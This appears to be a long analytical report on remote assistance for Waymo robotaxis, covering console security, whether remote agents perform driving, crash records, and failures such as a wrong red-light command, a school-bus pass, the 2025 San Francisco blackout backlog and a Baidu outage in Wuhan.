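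According to Templeton, Waymo's solution is to give these special commands only to trusted agents in the United States, who work on more heavily secured computers. Agents overseas may have to pass such problems on, which causes a modest delay. Waymo's letter confirms only part of this. It says that only the company's American Event Response Team handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex, urgent tasks, and that each agent's account is limited to the functions the agent is certified to perform. It does not specify who may tell a car to ignore an obstacle or a traffic signal.

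Waymo also encrypts the connection, requires hardware-based authentication and bans personal electronic devices from the operations floor. Templeton suggests an external audit of its security. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, already audited the remote assistance programme in 2025, including its cybersecurity, and spent several days at one of the centres.

Templeton concludes that the threat is not large, because an intruder could apparently only move a car "very slowly". That limit applies to direct control of the car, but not obviously to a false answer about a red light, which he lists among the riskier commands. The better reason for reassurance is that Waymo's agents wait for requests. An intruder at one console would have to wait for a car to request help and could not choose a car and send it somewhere. The car would also still brake for anything it detected in its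 way. But a stream of false answers could strand cars across a city, or send some of them into junctions at the wrong moment.

### Whether an adviser is driving

Peña told the senators that the Waymo vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that being in charge of a task does not mean performing all of it. When an agent tells a car what colour a traffic light is, he argues, the agent performs part of the driving, whoever steers. Peña had also described the agent's information as just one additional input, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer that sets a modern car's power.

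SAE's standard gives each side some support. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, and recognising and responding to objects and events, which covers reading a traffic light. But it also defines remote assistance separately from remote driving, and Waymo cites those definitions in its letter.

The traffic light is Koopman's best example because the car cannot easily check a remote agent's answer. If the car relies on that answer to enter the junction, the agent has made the decision that matters most for safety. Waymo's assurance that the car can reject advice does not address this problem, and a Waymo agent has told a car the wrong colour for a light.

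But Koopman goes too far when he suggests that anyone whose input directly causes a crash is in some sense a driver. A road worker who causes a crash by waving a car into oncoming traffic may be to blame for it, but is not driving. Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help. But Level 2 requires constant human supervision, which Waymo's agents do not provide. They make single decisions for the car, which is a narrower job than driving it.

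Waymo has a tool that comes closer to remote driving. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, says in a footnote that Event Response agents can remotely move a car "at a very low speed over a very short distance", for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Templeton calls the system Pullover Assist and says agents operate it from a keyboard. He treats it as the one exception to Waymo's rule that the car makes the final decision.

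In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that the tool moves the car at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and that nobody had used it outside training. Waymo also says that none of its staff can start driving a car remotely, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that lets a person move a stopped car out of a traffic lane. On Templeton's scale, using the tool counts as remote driving, but it is so slow and rare that it hardly affects whether the car drives itself.

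Templeton accepts that the cars are not autonomous in the strictest sense. He jokes that a strictly autonomous car might refuse to take its owner to the office because it would rather go to the beach. He uses the word as roboticists do, for a vehicle that is ever "on its own" without full-time supervision. He thinks humans will always have some role, and that what matters is how large it is and whether their labour is cheap enough for affordable rides.

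Markey's staff argue that the companies' claims of autonomy are weaker if people help the cars frequently. By Templeton's definition, frequent advice would not make a car less autonomous, but it would enlarge the human role that he says matters. Without the companies' figures, neither Markey's staff nor Templeton can show whether that role is large or small.

Koopman cares less about the word "autonomous" than about who is accountable for an agent's mistake and what qualifications the agent should have. Templeton's definition does not settle either question, because a car can drive itself for nearly the whole trip and still depend on an agent's judgment at one junction.

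### What the crash record can settle

Koopman writes that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record is direct evidence on this, because it includes any crashes caused by remote assistants' mistakes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,030.

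Those are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

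These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars and agents together crash less often than human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Agents answer too slowly to prevent sudden collisions, so the onboard system must be almost entirely responsible for avoiding them.

Nobody can tell from the record how many crashes the agents prevented earlier by keeping a car out of a closed lane or a flooded street. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare its cars with and without advice, or at least publish how often an answer changed what the car did. A crash count also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. In November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, although Waymo said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

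## A red light, a school bus and a blackout: when remote help fails

Remote advice can fail because the answer is wrong or because it comes too late. Both have happened to Waymo.

### The red light

In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi entered a junction on a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light on the cross street fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, but nobody reported an injury. Koopman, who recounts the incident, takes it as proof that bad remote advice can cause dangerous driving on real roads.

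In a March 2024 Forbes column, Templeton called the incident serious and asked how human and robot errors differ, particularly in the public's eyes. The podcast The Driverless Digest gives the column's title as *Waymo Runs A Red Light And The Difference Between Humans And Robots*. The case suits the question because anyone at the junction would have blamed the robot for a person's mistake.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, describes one way such a mistake can happen. An operator told a Waymo to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video but had already turned red on the street. Axios' *Which way, Waymo?* (2026) reports her example without a date, so it may not be the January 2024 incident. Cummings thinks having the agents closer would help, but a light can change while even a nearby agent looks,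 decides and clicks. A car should therefore discard an answer about a traffic light after a moment and request a new one.

### The school bus

By January 2026 Waymo already had a known problem with school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman (2026) traces it to Atlanta in September 2025, at the start of the school year. Waymo announced a fix in November, but the violations continued, and on 10 December it recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Waymo said a car might stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

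The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes a later case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo was driving east on an undivided street in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

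The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

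Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The agent worked in the United States, so the senators' objections to staff in the Philippines do not apply here.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the car accepted the answer. A likely reason is that the car detected nothing that conflicted with it. The lane ahead was clear, and the only reason to stay stopped was the state of the bus's signals, which the car had asked about.

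Even so, a car need not treat one answer as final. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90% sure it sees a bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. The chance that the signals are active after the agent says "No" is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

An 8% chance of driving past children as they board is far too high when the alternative is to wait a minute. A second "No" from another agent would cut it to about 0.1% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they might not be, since both would be looking at the same video. The car could also wait until it saw the stop arms fold in. If the car had been only 50% sure at first, a single "No" would have cut the risk to 1%. The right rule therefore depends on how confident the car was, which Waymo has not published.

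Koopman says that when a car acts on bad advice, "that is still the computer's fault for accepting bad advice", and he would hold the manufacturer responsible. He strongly opposes blaming the remote agent, who would then serve as a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main purpose is to absorb blame for a machine's failure. The school-bus case supports him on this point. The agent made the kind of mistake that people will always make occasionally, and only Waymo could have built in a second check.

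### The blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests. The agents fell behind, and cars stood in traffic waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

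The backlog took hours to build. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars handled the early part of the blackout well but sent more and more requests as it lasted into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages there, or about two per car. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Several accounts of the hearing give the number of stoppages as the number of cars, reporting that more than 1,500 stalled.

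On KQED's radio programme *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* (2026), Templeton offered a reconstruction of why so many cars had requested remote help at once. In his account, the cars followed the rules for a four-way stop, but human drivers do not know those rules well and after a while began "doing a lot of weird things". The cars could no longer predict what the drivers would do, so they all decided to "phone home to mama" at the same time. Waymo blamed the scale of the blackout and its system's caution at dark junctions. Templeton's account adds a plausible reason why the requests rose during the evening, when the lights had been out for hours.

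### How a backlog grows

In a hypothetical case, each operator serves 40 cars, and each car sends one request an hour that takes 30 seconds to answer. The operator then has 20 minutes of work an hour. If each car sends six requests an hour instead, the operator gets 120 minutes of work every hour, and the backlog grows for as long as requests keep coming at that rate.

| Requests per car per hour | Operator's work per hour | Backlog added per hour |
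|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | None |
| 3 | 60 minutes | None on average, but no slack |
| 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

In practice the backlog is limited, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes between requests. The operator can answer 120 requests an hour, or three per car, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other ten, so at any moment half of the 40 cars are stopped in the street. The stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which may confuse other robotaxis. If the cars then need help after every five minutes of driving, 30 of the 40 will be stopped.

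Waymo's figures suggest that a shortage of agents was not its only problem. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, the total would have been 58 hours of work. Seventy agents, the number Waymo reported having on duty two months later, could do that in 50 minutes. They also serve other cities, but the crossings were spread over an afternoon and an evening. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars sent repeated requests, or Waymo managed the queue badly.

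Smith suspected bad queue management before Waymo had given an explanation. He has seen companies across the industry use inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and he thinks these can cause worse delays than a lack of staff alone. He also noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, agents have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Waymo could settle whether queue management caused the delays by publishing how many requests it received and how long each one took.

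### Waiting in a traffic lane

Smith objects mainly to where the cars waited. He says a car that just pauses in an active lane while it waits for advice is arguably Level 3, not Level 4. A Level 3 car drives itself but relies on a person to take over when prompted. That label fits a Waymo awkwardly, since its passengers and agents are not there to take over the driving. But Smith is right that a car blocking a junction has not done all that Level 4 requires.

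For a single car at a confusing junction, stopping is usually safer than guessing. Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, said on the same programme as Templeton that the industry has defined safety as avoiding collisions. By that definition, which leaves out what happens to everyone behind the car, stopping wherever the car is is always the best choice.

During the blackout, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that first responders moved by hand.

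Templeton said on 7 January that, as far as he could tell, "nobody was really in any danger" and traffic was "gummed up a little bit". Waymo had not yet released its count of stoppages. On 9 January it refused to give the number at a state regulator's conference, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Evidence from the March hearing shows that Templeton's judgment was too mild. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance is dangerous, even if no source reports that a patient was harmed.

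Help can also come too late when there is no backlog. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo making a U-turn stopped sideways across a road in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and, after nearly a minute, drove it away. Waymo says the incident lasted less than three minutes, and police say it had no serious consequences.

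### Waymo's changes and the case for permits

Waymo's main remedy is for its cars to request help less often. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began sending all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". In the example above, cutting the requests from six an hour to two would reduce the operator's work from 120 minutes to 40. It would also leave more decisions to the car at junctions where human drivers are behaving unpredictably. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents' answers changed what the cars did, which Waymo has not disclosed.

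Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline dispatchers further and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many people it had added. A state law gave it until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders could reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the hearing that the company kept the service running so that passengers could reach their destinations. Waymo could have largely met both concerns by finishing the trips under way and accepting no new ones in the area.

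Koopman and Cummings both want to require additional permits for robotaxi companies whose fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. To get one, a company would have to show that it could handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants federal rules that require backup remote operations. Smart Cities Dive reports on a forthcoming law review article that proposes that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

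It makes sense to link the permit to fleet size because a company with a bigger fleet may have little spare capacity in an emergency. It normally needs fewer staff per car, but that saving disappears when one event confuses every car in a district. The number of cars in one city would be a better threshold than the national total, since a blackout or an earthquake strikes one place.

### When the network fails too

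The San Francisco blackout was a fairly mild test, because agents could still reach the cars. Tumlin points out that an earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, while rubble blocks the roads and fires burn. More agents and a better queue would not help cars that had lost their connection. The city had asked robotaxi companies about this scenario for six years. He says they answered that the cars would stop wherever they were and wait for rescue.

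Something like this may have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped, many of them on expressways. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions some collisions and links the stoppage to the cars' dependence on central cloud systems. Police reported no injuries and said only that they suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026). The episode description for Elon Musk Podcast's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Paralyzes Wuhan Traffic* (2026) goes further and says that a cloud fault cut the cars' communications, but it is weak evidence. If that claim is correct, the cars broke Templeton's rule that a car must stay safe when its network fails.

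China responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). According to the podcast, ministries also want cars to have a fallback system that can navigate without a connection. Such a rule would address the problem Tumlin describes more directly than hiring more remote staff would.

### Judging the mistakes of people and robots

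Templeton partly answered his 2024 question when he discussed the blackout. "Robots don't make the same mistake twice," he said, then corrected himself to say that their programmers fix a mistake once they have learned from it. He expects that robotaxis will always make mistakes, so he would judge companies by how they adapt and whether they are improving. The host replied that people might judge them on both the mistakes and the response.

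Templeton's view has some merit. One update can correct every car in a fleet, whereas perhaps nobody learned anything from the five human drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. But because the cars share software, one flaw can affect all of them until the company fixes it.

The school bus incidents are a hard case for his claim. Waymo announced a fix in November 2025 and a recall in December, but its cars still passed stopped buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case on 25 March. These incidents may not all involve the same mistake. On 12 January the car stopped correctly, but a remote agent then gave it the wrong answer. Improving how cars recognise buses will not stop agents from making such errors, though Waymo could change how much its cars rely on agents.

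Waymo's cars also ran into new kinds of problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for as the service expanded to 15 American cities. KQED reported that San Francisco's mayor called for tighter state rules after a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026. Templeton's standard allows for new mistakes, but outsiders must be able to tell them from old ones. To meet that standard, Waymo would have to publish the cause of each failure and whether an agent's answer contributed.
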